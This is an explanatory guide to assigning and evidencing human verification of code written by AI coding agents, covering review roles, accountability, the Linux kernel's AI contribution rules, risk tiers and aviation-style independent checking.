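# Assigning and evidencing human verification of AI-generated engineering work

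## How engineering work is reviewed, and what AI authorship changes

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the software other people use. Review is meant both to catch mistakes and to keep colleagues familiar with code they may later have to repair. When an AI system has written the change, an organisation must also decide which person verifies that it is fit to use and who is accountable for that judgement.

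Code review is older than the websites where most of it now takes place. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the code inspections of the 1970s, which were formal, in-person meetings. Pair programming followed in the 1990s and 2000s, with two developers working on the same code together and discussing it as they went. As teams spread across distant sites, the discussion moved to shared tools, where colleagues read a change and comment on it when they have time.

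### From task to release

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds customers twice when they press the refund button twice. Somebody files the problem as a task, and an engineer assigns it to a coding agent, an AI system that does programming work over many steps. The agent makes a separate working copy of the shop's code, called a branch, and finds the function that issues refunds. It rewrites the function so that a second request for the same order returns the first refund instead of paying again. Then it adds a test for the double press, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that must pass a check before joining the shared code. The code-hosting platform displays the pull request as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

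The submitter is the person who puts a change forward and answers for its content, whoever or whatever wrote it. An engineer who hands a task to an AI agent is the submitter of the resulting change, even if the agent opens the pull request under its own name.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), an automated process that builds the program with the change included and runs its tests. CI can show that the new refund function passes the existing tests, but not that those tests cover the right cases. The verifier, the person the team names to check a change against stated criteria and evidence, has to judge that. The verifier reads the diff and notices that the function recognises a repeated refund by the order number alone, so a customer who returns two items from one order, a week apart, would get money back for only the first. The verifier asks for a correction, the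 agent revises the code, and CI runs again.

Refund code handles money, so the shop has made its payments team the code owner, meaning the person or team in charge of a part of the codebase. The platform can require the code owner's approval for changes to that part. The approver is the party whose approval the platform requires. The verifier and approver are usually the same person, here a payments engineer, but they can be different, and some products let an AI system give the approval. Branch protection, a group of platform settings, blocks the change until CI passes and the approval is in place. A checkpoint like this is called a review gate. Somebody then merges the change, making it part of the shared codebase.

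Customers do not have the new refund function yet. A team will often run merged code in a staging environment, a private copy of the live system, then deploy it to customers and watch for errors. A fault that passes every gate and turns up after release is called an escaped defect. Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes much the same stages there (plan, code, test, deploy, monitor) in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. AI writes about 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but Clinton says developers from more traditional organisations would recognise the names and purposes of the stages.

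### Checking, approving and answering

The payments engineer in the example checked the change and approved it, while the submitter remained answerable for it. Checking, approving and being answerable can each happen without the others, though people tend to describe all three as "somebody reviewed it". A security specialist may read the diff and find the fault but have no power to block the merge. A team lead may have that power and use it on a colleague's word, without opening the diff. The submitter has no power to approve the change and may not have looked at it closely, but will still have to answer for it if customers lose money.

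In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents, and of the platform controls around them, with the terms of service of seven providers. They recorded separately who may cause an event such as a merge, who has to check it, and which party the terms hold responsible for the output. They point out that an approval records that someone with authority acted, but not what that person understood.

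The definition of accountability by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens is standard in writing on governance. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the shop's refunds go wrong, the actor is the submitter, and the forum might be the head of engineering, an auditor or a court. Under this definition, a person named in a log is not accountable if nobody is entitled to question them, or if they are willing to take the blame but cannot explain why the function works as it does.

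A coding agent does not fit the definition well. It can produce an explanation on request, often a fluent one, but consequences do not affect it. Dorner and colleagues describe this as a partial delegation, in which tools take over some of the work of evaluating a change but cannot bear responsibility for it, and developers remain formally accountable for a judgement they only partly made.

### What review did for human-written code

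Reviewers did not reliably catch bugs before coding agents, so AI-era review should not be measured as if they had. Farrag and Saber summarize the main findings from that earlier period. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft by subject and found that defects ranked fourth of nine categories, with 14% of comments, compared with 29% for code improvements. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka and colleagues reported that about 15% of reviewers' comments concerned possible defects and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily later engineers can understand and change the code.

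These shares do not measure the value of the comments. One comment that stops a double refund may be worth more than twenty about variable names. The counts also do not show how many bugs the reviewers missed, so they do not quite support the second paper's title. But they do make a long comment thread poor evidence that anybody looked for defects.

Review at Google was also quick. Sadowski and colleagues found that over 80% of changes went through at most one round of resolving comments, and that authors committed 70% of changes less than 24 hours after sending them out for a first review. This speed could equally reflect careless review or small, well-prepared changes.

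McIntosh and colleagues came closer to measuring results. They studied three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which are libraries for scientific visualisation and medical image analysis. Components whose changes had drawn little participation from reviewers, including changes approved without any discussion, had more defects after release. This is a correlation, and neglected components may well receive little testing as well as little discussion, in which case more discussion would not solve the problem. Still, of the four studies, it gives the best grounds for thinking that a review is less effective when nobody engages with the change. Farrag and Saber caution that the Microsoft and Google studies each cover a single company, so their findings suggest a tendency but don't measure the field as a whole.

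Review also served as what Dorner and colleagues call a communication network, and it spread responsibility through a team. None of these numbers measure that effect. If a person wrote a change and a colleague read it carefully, two people knew how that part of the system worked.

### What changes when an agent writes the code

AI's share of new code has risen fast, though companies count it in different ways. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the share rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. This figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The most recent figure, from the amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, is more than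 90% of code contributions in September 2026, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). "Contributions" may be a wider category than production lines, so the rise from 80% to 90% could be smaller than it looks.

In April 2026, Google reported that 75% of its new code was AI-generated, up from 50% the previous autumn (Google, 2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Google describes this code as AI-generated and approved by engineers, which doesn't show how closely the engineers read it.

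Output per engineer has also grown, and the measures diverge even more. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, Europa Press quotes the prospectus as saying that the daily average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures probably do not belong to the same series, since a few people running many agents can pull an average far above what is typical. Meta's figures are much lower. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, and 80% in a year among "power users". "Output" is a looser term than lines merged, and the period is earlier, so the gap between the companies may be a poor guide to how much either gains from AI.

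Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But reviewers take as long to read lines of little value as valuable ones, so the volume of code is a better guide to their workload than the gain in productivity. At Anthropic, an engineer oversaw Claude as it shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, and estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work.

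The increase extends well beyond AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received roughly one billion commits (saved changes to a codebase) in 2025. According to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many commits are never reviewed, so these figures measure production and only loosely indicate the demand for review.

Reading code has not become correspondingly easier. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank between December 2024 and November 2025. The median respondent spent about three hours a week on code review. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it, 30% about the same and 23% less. Several connected the increase with AI, and one foresaw "less writing and tons more of reading". These are self-reports and forecasts from volunteers, but simple arithmetic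 supports the expected increase. If review time grew in proportion to code, an eightfold increase in code would raise three hours a week to 24, and a 45-fold increase would raise it to 135 of the week's 168 hours.

The effect on a whole team follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. If a fraction *p* of a job's time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, writing it eight times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to three, a speed-up of about 3.3. Review then takes two thirds of the time instead of a fifth. Even if writing took no time, the whole job would be only five times as fast. Clinton reports first-hand that once most developers were running several agents at once, the team could move only as fast as people could review.

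A team in that position can let work pile up, read it less carefully, or read less of it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a review product, reported hearing from customers that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic had a product to sell, but it also described review as a bottleneck in its own engineering. It now has AI reviewers examine its pull requests and, as Clinton explains, reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code.

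Better code from the agents would only partly ease the problem. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, judged Claude's code to be about as good as human code by mid-2026. But if agents write eight times as many lines with the same number of faults per line, eight times as many faults will get through unless the checks catch a larger share of them.

AI authorship also makes polished code weaker evidence that the submitter understands it. When people wrote code by hand, clear structure and sensible tests were hard to produce without understanding the problem, so they suggested, though never proved, that the submitter knew what the change did. A coding agent produces the same polish whether or not the submitter has read any of the code. The double-refund fix in the example would have been tidy and come with a passing test, but it would have handled customers who return two items incorrectly.

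Submitters do lose track in this way. Anthropic quotes one employee who, in an internal discussion, described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark, and the same person also described days when everything works well. But a submitter in that state cannot give the explanation that Bovens's definition requires. If asked why the shop treated two returns as one, the submitter would have to ask the agent, and the verifier may be the first person to read the change.

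## Naming the person who answers for a change

The choice of verifier matters a great deal because the verifier may be the first person to read a change. The submitter is usually the person who gave the agent its task, but the team has to choose the verifier. In the refund example, the verifier found the fault because they knew that customers sometimes return two items from one order on different days. Many good engineers would not have known that and would have approved the change.

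### Who can do the checking

Having submitters check their own changes takes the least time, because they already know the task, what they told the agent and which of its suggestions they rejected, and nobody else has to stop work. But they also review the code with their own misunderstandings. An engineer who thinks an order can be refunded only once will instruct the agent on that assumption, and then see nothing wrong with code that follows it.

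An independent peer, a colleague on the same team who took no part in the work, is less likely to share the misunderstanding. However, the review interrupts the peer's own work, and learning the background takes time. Peers also depend on what the submitter tells them, and they may not want to hold up a colleague who will soon be reviewing their work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Most of what respondents wanted before putting effort into a review had to come from the submitter: a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, validation beyond CI, and prompt answers to questions. They also wanted to know who would maintain the code after it was merged. The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". The answers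 are self-reports, many about imagined scenarios, so reviewers under pressure may accept less.

A code owner knows the history of one part of the system, such as why an odd line is there and what broke the last time somebody removed it. The owner will also have to deal with any problems the change causes. On a busy part of the codebase, though, changes have to wait for one person's review, and they stop altogether when that person is on holiday. Making a team the owner shortens the wait, but then each member can assume that another has read the change.

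Senior engineers can often see how a change will affect systems that its submitter has never worked on, and they have the standing to refuse it. Amazon reportedly turned to senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But a senior engineer may not know the code in question, and one who must approve every change soon has no time to read any of them closely.

Specialists in security or law can catch problems the others would miss, such as a way to steal card numbers or a licence that forbids the shop to reuse a piece of code. Their time is expensive, and they usually answer a narrow question. A security engineer who finds no way to steal card numbers has not checked that customers get the right amount back, but colleagues who see the approval may assume that somebody has. The team can avoid this misunderstanding by recording the question the specialist was asked along with the answer.

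For most changes, the best verifier is a code owner who took no part in the work, with a specialist added when the change raises a question the owner cannot answer. An independent peer is enough when no single owner knows the code better than the rest of the team.

### Keeping the submitter and the verifier apart

Two people catch more faults than one only if they miss different things. Suppose the submitter and the verifier each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of faults get past both (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If they miss the same faults, 40% get through. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, and someone rereading their own work probably still misses close to 40%.

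Coding agents blur this separation. Someone who gives an agent a task, reads what it produces and asks for corrections can feel like a reviewer, and may look like one on the platform if the pull request is in the agent's name. Rahman and colleagues cite Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. When there was review, automated agents did a substantial part of it, and the humans were often steering the coding agent instead of judging its code independently. A long exchange between a person and an agent is therefore weak evidence that a second person looked at the change.

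Treating whoever directed the agent as the submitter settles most questions about who answers for a change. Platform settings can enforce part of that rule, but they can't detect every case. A verifier can ask for a correction and remain a verifier, but one who takes over the conversation with the agent and redesigns a refund function, for example, also becomes a submitter, and somebody else should check the result.

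A one-person team cannot separate the two roles, and neither can a larger team for code that only one member understands. The sole developer can trade reviews with somebody on another project or pay an outsider to read the riskiest changes. If neither is possible, it helps to write down what the change should do before looking at the agent's code, and to come back to the code a day later. A different AI system may also find faults, but it cannot answer for the decision to merge. If nobody else has read the change, the developer should record it as self-checked so that nobody later assumes a second person read it.

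### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its contributors email changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after a part of the code. A patch's description ends with lines called tags, which list people's names and what they did. Most of the kernel's rules for AI build on these tags, which were in use long before coding agents existed.

A person who adds a Signed-off-by tag to a change certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. *Submitting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, has the full text. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own sign-offs, so the tags also record the route it took. The certificate covers where the code came from and whether the project may use it, but not whether it works.

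The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by tag, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. When an AI assistant finds a bug and writes a fix, it must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

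A sign-off looks the same whether or not the person read the code. The companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, and maintainers can ask for a fuller explanation to check this. Maintainers may reject work that its contributor cannot defend without reviewing it in detail. In Bovens's terms, the maintainer acts as the forum, and can question the submitter before the merge as well as after something has gone wrong.

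Other tags record what people besides the submitter did, and Mintlify's *submitting patches*, a copy of the kernel's guide, summarises them:

- Reviewed-by means that the person carried out a technical review and found the patch acceptable.
- Acked-by means that a maintainer or other interested party accepts the patch without having reviewed it thoroughly.
- Tested-by means that the person ran the patch successfully in some environment. It has no bearing on whether the design is sound.

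Contributors need permission before adding any of these tags in someone else's name. A Reviewed-by tag also stands for a longer statement, in which reviewers confirm that they raised their concerns with the submitter and know of no problem that should keep the patch out, but don't guarantee that the patch will work. Most companies' tools record all of this as a single "approved". In the kernel, an approver who trusted a colleague's reading would give an Acked-by, while one who spent an hour on the code would give a Reviewed-by.

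The rule on declaring AI help has been much less stable. When the policy first appeared, in version 7.0, the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to add an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool and the exact model version. Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons in a mailing-list reply. The tag would help the project find patches that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to some kind of security flaw. Corbet would not predict whether either use would prove valuable.

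In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed a patch to shorten the tag, arguing that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and gave maintainers little information. The Linux kernel documentation then specified "Assisted-by: LLM" and allowed specialised analysis tools to be listed too. Another proposal would have removed the tag, on the grounds that the data was flawed and nobody had a clear purpose for it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas: "We want to know if a LLM is being used."

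Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 leading developers met in Prague on 8 October and agreed to drop the tag. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle had carried it, about 10%, while one maintainer at the meeting guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others did not disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Kroah-Hartman now supported removal as well. Maintainers had not yet merged the removal when Linuxiac reported on 16 October, but the current documentation no longer has a section on the tag.

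Contributors still have to disclose their use of AI. Under the guidelines on tool-generated content, they should say which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested it, and include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. The developers in Prague suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, objects that when terrible defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether a language model wrote the code. That was already true of the 90% of patches without a tag. But the kernel has lost something, because anyone could search the code's history for tags, while cover letters generally stay in the email archive. The loss affects research into which tools cause faults more than accountability, since the sign-off still names a person.

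### Torvalds's objection to special rules

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, opposed special treatment of AI from the start. In January 2026 another developer wanted to criticize "AI slop", meaning careless machine-generated patches, in the documentation. Torvalds replied that a rule about slop would be pointless because the people who send it will not label it. He also did not want the documentation to portray AI as either a disaster or a revolution, and in an email excerpted in Briefly's *Linus*, he asked for a statement that AI was "just a tool".

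The Linux kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content apply whenever a tool of any kind produced a meaningful part of a contribution. Their examples include a chatbot that writes a function, software that translates a patch's description from another language, and Coccinelle, a program that has made rule-based edits to kernel code for years. Hansen (2026), in the message that added the guidelines to the kernel, said that they contained fundamentally no new or unique rules.

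*AI Coding Assistants*, however, kept a tag for AI until October, so the kernel project at first only partly addressed Torvalds's objection. Now that the tag is gone, the main rules specific to AI are the procedure for finding and fixing bugs and the ban on AI signing off. The ban treats AI much like other tools, such as compilers, which cannot certify anything either.

The developer Laurent Pinchart argued in October that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds answered that he might as well forbid compilers, and that what mattered was whether people understood their code. This does not fully answer Pinchart, because Torvalds himself had said in January that the documentation was for "good actors", and a good actor who reads a disclosure rule will follow it. The 10% figure was the stronger argument against the tag, because a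 maintainer could infer nothing from a missing tag.

Individual maintainers can set stricter terms for the parts they look after. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), banned AI-generated and AI-assisted patches from the staging drivers, where many newcomers learn to contribute. The only exceptions are security fixes that the submitter has tested on the actual hardware. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes him apparently using AI to search for bugs himself, and telling reviewers to verify his fixes independently before trusting them.

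### How common such rules are

Few projects have gone as far as the kernel in writing down their rules. Hora and Robbes, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which are roughly users' bookmarks. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required human involvement. About 87 of the 1,000 projects therefore had an explicit rule that a human must take part. More may expect it in practice, since a project without an AI policy can still hold contributors to its ordinary rules.

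Hora and colleagues later analysed 281 policies and found a similar pattern. Most permitted some use of AI, often requiring human participation, accountability and disclosure. RedMonk, an analyst firm, surveyed 86 major organisations and counted 72 formal policies, a far higher rate than among popular repositories. Foundations and large projects probably receive more AI-written contributions, and they are more likely to have somebody whose job includes writing rules. RedMonk found complete bans mostly among lower-level system projects, where reviewers' time is scarcest. Among operating systems, It's FOSS reports that Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics, and that NetBSD requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds such code.

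A disclosure rule seldom produces full disclosure, as the kernel project found. *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) measured explicit signs of AI involvement in 5,682 repositories behind the software packages that other programs depend on most. The share of commits with such a sign rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Some of that increase must come from greater use of AI and some from greater willingness to disclose it, but the figures cannot separate the two. Even the July 2026 share is far below the proportions of AI-written code that large companies report.

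Policies may still do some good. Chen and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues also summarise, found more disclosure and richer review discussion in projects that had adopted explicit AI policies. This is an association, and projects that write a policy may already have been reviewing more carefully. For a company choosing its own rules, requiring a named human for every change looks like a safer basis than requiring disclosure. The company can check whether a name is present, but it often can't check whether a contributor who declared no AI use was telling the truth.

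### Whether a name is enough

Engineers often decide who answers for a change by the slogan "you merge it, you own it". This gives every merged change an owner, and people who expect to answer for a change have a reason to look at it first. The rule also suits open source, where submitters often disappear. Pinto and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that casual contributors made up nearly half of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of commits. The maintainers who merge those contributions have to look after them under any policy.

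But the slogan assumes that whoever merges a change was able to judge it. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe organisations where the approval process runs correctly, but there is no longer anyone with both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it. They argue that this happens once agents produce changes faster than people can verify them. Approvers then rely on substitutes such as passing tests. More automated testing makes the problem worse in their account, because it gives approvers more reassuring signals without giving them more time to read.

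Suppose the shop's payments engineer can spend 20 hours a week verifying changes and a proper check takes half an hour, which is enough time for 40 changes. If the team's agents open 120 a week, either 80 must wait and the backlog grows every week, or the engineer must check each one in ten minutes. Under "you merge it, you own it", the engineer would answer for all 120. If the two-returns fault slipped through in one of the ten-minute checks, blaming the engineer would hide its cause, which was somebody else's decision to run that many agents with one verifier.

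Besides time, a named person needs authority, competence and information, but they can click the approve button while lacking any of these. They must have the authority to refuse the change, even when a manager wants it released that afternoon. They must know that part of the system well enough to recognise a wrong answer. They also need information such as what the submitter asked the agent to do and what the tests covered.

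Understanding a change may well be harder than naming someone to answer for it. In *Polycentric Generative‑Assurance Theory*, Safaei Pour, Abhari and Fathi analysed Reddit discussions of AI-generated code and sorted the concerns of testers and reviewers into twelve challenges. The most prevalent was difficulty understanding how the code worked, and the least prevalent was attribution and credit. The posts date from March 2025 or earlier, and an AI model did much of the sorting, so the ranking is only a rough guide to what worries teams now.

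Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is theoretical and treats human capacity as fixed. But a company can train more verifiers or limit how many changes its agents open, so the vacuum is avoidable. The person who merges a change usually has no power to do either. Whoever sets the number of agents and verifiers does, and should answer for the balance between them. The slogan works reasonably well for a team where merging is voluntary and everyone has time to read. For other teams, it should also make a manager answerable for giving the owner what the job requires.

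Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not class coding tools as high-risk as such, so most teams that use them have no duty under this article. The article is also about overseeing an AI system in use, not reviewing the code it writes. It is still a useful model for an internal rule because it makes the organisation responsible for choosing and equipping the overseer.

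### One team's table

Suppose the shop's payments team has eight members. Amina leads it, and Ben, Chloe, Dan, Elena, Farid, Grace and Hugo write code with agents. They want one page that shows who does what for each part of their code.

In the team's first draft, Chloe verifies refunds, card charging and the ledger, which records what the shop has paid and is owed, because she knows them best. The team then counts its pull requests and finds that it merges about 64 a week, 36 of them in those parts: 14 for refunds, 10 for card charging and 12 for the ledger. At half an hour each, Chloe would spend 18 hours a week verifying. The team gives card charging to Ben and the ledger to Elena, who both know the code well enough, which leaves Chloe with seven hours. That is still more than twice the three-hour median in the survey by Dorner and colleagues, so Amina takes away some of Chloe's other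 work.

| Part of the code | Submits | Verifies | Approves | Deputy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Anyone on the team | Chloe | Chloe | Dan |
| Card charging | Ben, Chloe or Elena | Ben, plus a security engineer if the change touches card numbers | Ben | Elena |
| Ledger | Chloe, Elena or Farid | Elena | Amina | Farid |
| Tax and invoices | Anyone on the team | Farid, plus the company lawyer for a new country | Farid | Chloe |
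| Checkout page | Anyone on the team | Grace | Grace | Hugo |
| Deployment settings | Ben or Hugo | Hugo | Amina | Ben |

The deputy verifies a change when the verifier is away or submitted it. If Ben submits a change to card charging, for example, Elena both verifies and approves it. Amina approves ledger changes because they must not go out while the accountants are closing the month. She relies on Elena's check of the code, and the team notes this at the foot of the page so that nobody mistakes Amina's approval for a second review of the code.

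The team tries the table on an awkward case. Chloe has submitted a refund change, and Dan, her deputy, is on holiday. Ben could read it, but he has never worked on refunds. They decide the change will wait for Dan unless customers are losing money. In that case, Amina can name another verifier in writing, and Dan will check the change when he returns. They also ask Elena to sit in on refund reviews, because one holiday left them without a qualified verifier.

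If the table had existed when Dan gave an agent the double-refund task, he would have been the submitter and Chloe the verifier. Before asking for her time, Dan would have had to be able to explain how the function recognises a repeated refund. Trying to explain it might have exposed the mistake, because after saying "by the order number" he might have wondered what happens when one order has two refunds.

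Dan still answers for that change after the merge. If he moves to another department, Chloe takes over the refund code, though she can still ask him to explain his decisions. Amina updates the page whenever somebody joins, leaves or changes duties, so that an urgent refund fix doesn't wait for a verifier who left months ago.

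## Deciding how much human checking each change needs

Under the payments team's table, Chloe checks every refund change, whether it rewrites the refund function or corrects a spelling mistake in an error message. If she spends half an hour on each, that is too long for the spelling correction and perhaps not long enough for the rewrite. Teams deal with this by sorting changes into risk tiers, based on the harm a fault could do, and giving all the changes in a tier the same amount of checking.

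### Sorting a change into a tier

Three tiers are enough for most teams. These steps place a change in the low, medium or high tier:

1. Name the worst thing that could plausibly happen if the change is wrong. A small inconvenience means the low tier, trouble for many customers the medium tier, and lost money or exposed personal data the high tier.
2. Ask whether restoring the old code would undo the harm. If not, raise the tier by one.
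3. Find out which other systems depend on the changed code. If there are several, raise the tier by one.
4. Ask whether a test could show the fault. If not, raise the tier by one.
5. Ask whether anybody on the team understands this part of the code well. If not, raise the tier by one.

The second step is easy to get wrong because reverting a change does not undo its effects. Hugo can restore the old refund function in minutes, but the shop will not get back money it has already sent out. In the third step, the number of lines is a poor guide, since a one-line change to a shared library can reach every service the shop runs. Tests easily reveal a rounding error, but they seldom reveal a fault that appears only when two requests arrive at the same instant, or one that comes from a misunderstanding of what customers do.

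At Customer.io, a company that sends messages for other businesses, good tests never lower a change's tier. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that a 500-line restructuring across 15 files has the same scope with or without tests, though tests give more confidence that it is safe. Customer.io's system therefore measures a change's complexity, adjusts for the riskiest area it touches, and only then checks whether tests and rollback plans provide strong enough evidence for that tier.

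| Change at the shop | Harm if wrong | What raises the tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling of an error message | Slight embarrassment | Nothing | Low |
| Add a filter to an internal sales report | A misleading report | Nobody understands the old report code | Medium |
| Show a delivery estimate at checkout | Many annoyed customers | Nothing | Medium |
| Upgrade the library that writes the shop's logs | Pages fail to load | Every service uses it | High |
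| Change how the refund function recognises a repeat | Lost money | Already in the top tier | High |

### Rules that a program can apply

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) turns similar questions into fixed rules for banks and other regulated businesses. The rules assign each coding task to one of three levels of oversight based on four properties: whether it affects a function that regulators say needs human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether the business can reverse it without harming customers, and whether it involves personal data.

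| Kang's level | Example | What a person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Lower the threshold for approving a loan | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorises deployment | Everything below, plus the times of the review, the reasons for approval and any modifications |
| Human over the loop | Add a date filter to a banking app | Approves deployment after the agent has written and tested the code | Everything below, plus the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation |
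| Automated with monitoring | Make an internal build tool retry after a failure | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | The classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, test and security results, and monitoring records |

The early approval at the top level can catch a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it. Before any code existed, Chloe could have told Dan that one order can have two refunds.

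Kang intends riskier tasks never to get less oversight, and gives a short proof. The published rules don't have that property, because the program stops at the first rule that matches, and it checks for direct contact with customers before it checks whether a regulated function depends on the code. An internal component that loan approval relies on directly goes to the top level of oversight, but it would go to the middle level if customers also used it directly. The rule that sends uncertain cases to the top level has the same problem, because it also comes after the customer rule. In addition, an internal task can be assigned to the automated level even if it is irreversible and involves personal data. Running every rule and keeping the strictest result would fix the ordering problem, but these internal tasks would still need a new rule.

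Kang estimates that the scheme would keep 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. Kang gets the central figure of 91% by assuming that 70% of tasks go to the automated level and run at 98% of full speed, and by making similar guesses for the other levels. There are no results from a real deployment, so a team would do better to base its estimate on its own counts.

### More checks or more independent ones

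Civil aviation has for decades based the amount of checking on how much harm a failure could cause. Regulators use a standard called DO-178C when they approve software for commercial aircraft. It has five levels, based on what a software failure could do to the aircraft and the people on board. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements. For some objectives, the person who verifies an item can't be the person who produced it.

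| Level | Objectives needing an independent verifier | All objectives | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 71 | Catastrophic (deaths, usually with the aircraft lost) |
| B | 18 | 69 | Hazardous (some passengers badly hurt or killed) |
| C | 5 | 62 | Major (a seriously overloaded crew) |
| D | 2 | 26 | Minor (inconvenience to passengers) |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same totals for levels A to D, but published counts of the independent objectives differ. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists 33, 21 and 8 for levels A, B and C. Each is three higher than the figure in the table, so the sources probably count different things. In both sets of counts, level B has 13 more independent objectives than level C, which matches the list in *Explicate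 ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US aviation regulator.

From level C to level A, the total number of objectives rises by only 15%, from 62 to 71, while the number that need an independent verifier rises sixfold. Software that could bring down an aircraft goes through mostly the same checks as software that could seriously overload the crew, but a second person must do many more of them. A software team can copy this by making a second verifier the first thing it adds for a high-risk change, ahead of a longer checklist.

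Under DO-178C, an independent verifier need not work for a different company or report to a different manager, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another seller of verification tools. A tool can also do the checking if its check is equivalent to a person's. But the programmer who writes the code should not write the tests of its detailed requirements, because a misreading of those requirements would then affect both. A coding agent that writes a function and its tests in one session breaks that rule.

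### Who sets the tier and who may lower it

A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems, separate from software development, sets the level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator, calls for developers to satisfy every objective for that level. Holloway and Graydon point out that if the assessment assigns level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic, critical errors are more likely to get through even when the developers follow the standard. They also note that developers waste effort if software whose failure would have only minor effects is assigned level A.

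Few software companies have a separate safety department, but any company can keep the decision about how much checking a change needs away from whoever wants it merged. The code owner writes the rules for their part of the code, and a program applies them wherever it can, for example based on which files changed. The submitter and the verifier can each raise the tier of a single change without approval. Only the code owner can lower it, and they must give a written reason. If the owner submitted the change, a deputy decides instead.

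Lowering the tier of a whole class of changes needs more caution because it affects every later change of that kind. Kang requires 20 consecutive deployments with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5%, and approval from the compliance department. An incident or a new link to a regulated function raises the tier immediately. But 20 deployments are weak evidence. If one change in 20 caused a problem, the chance of 20 in a row without one would still be 36% (0.95²⁰), so the compliance department should ask for more evidence than the count.

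### Merging low-risk changes without a human reader

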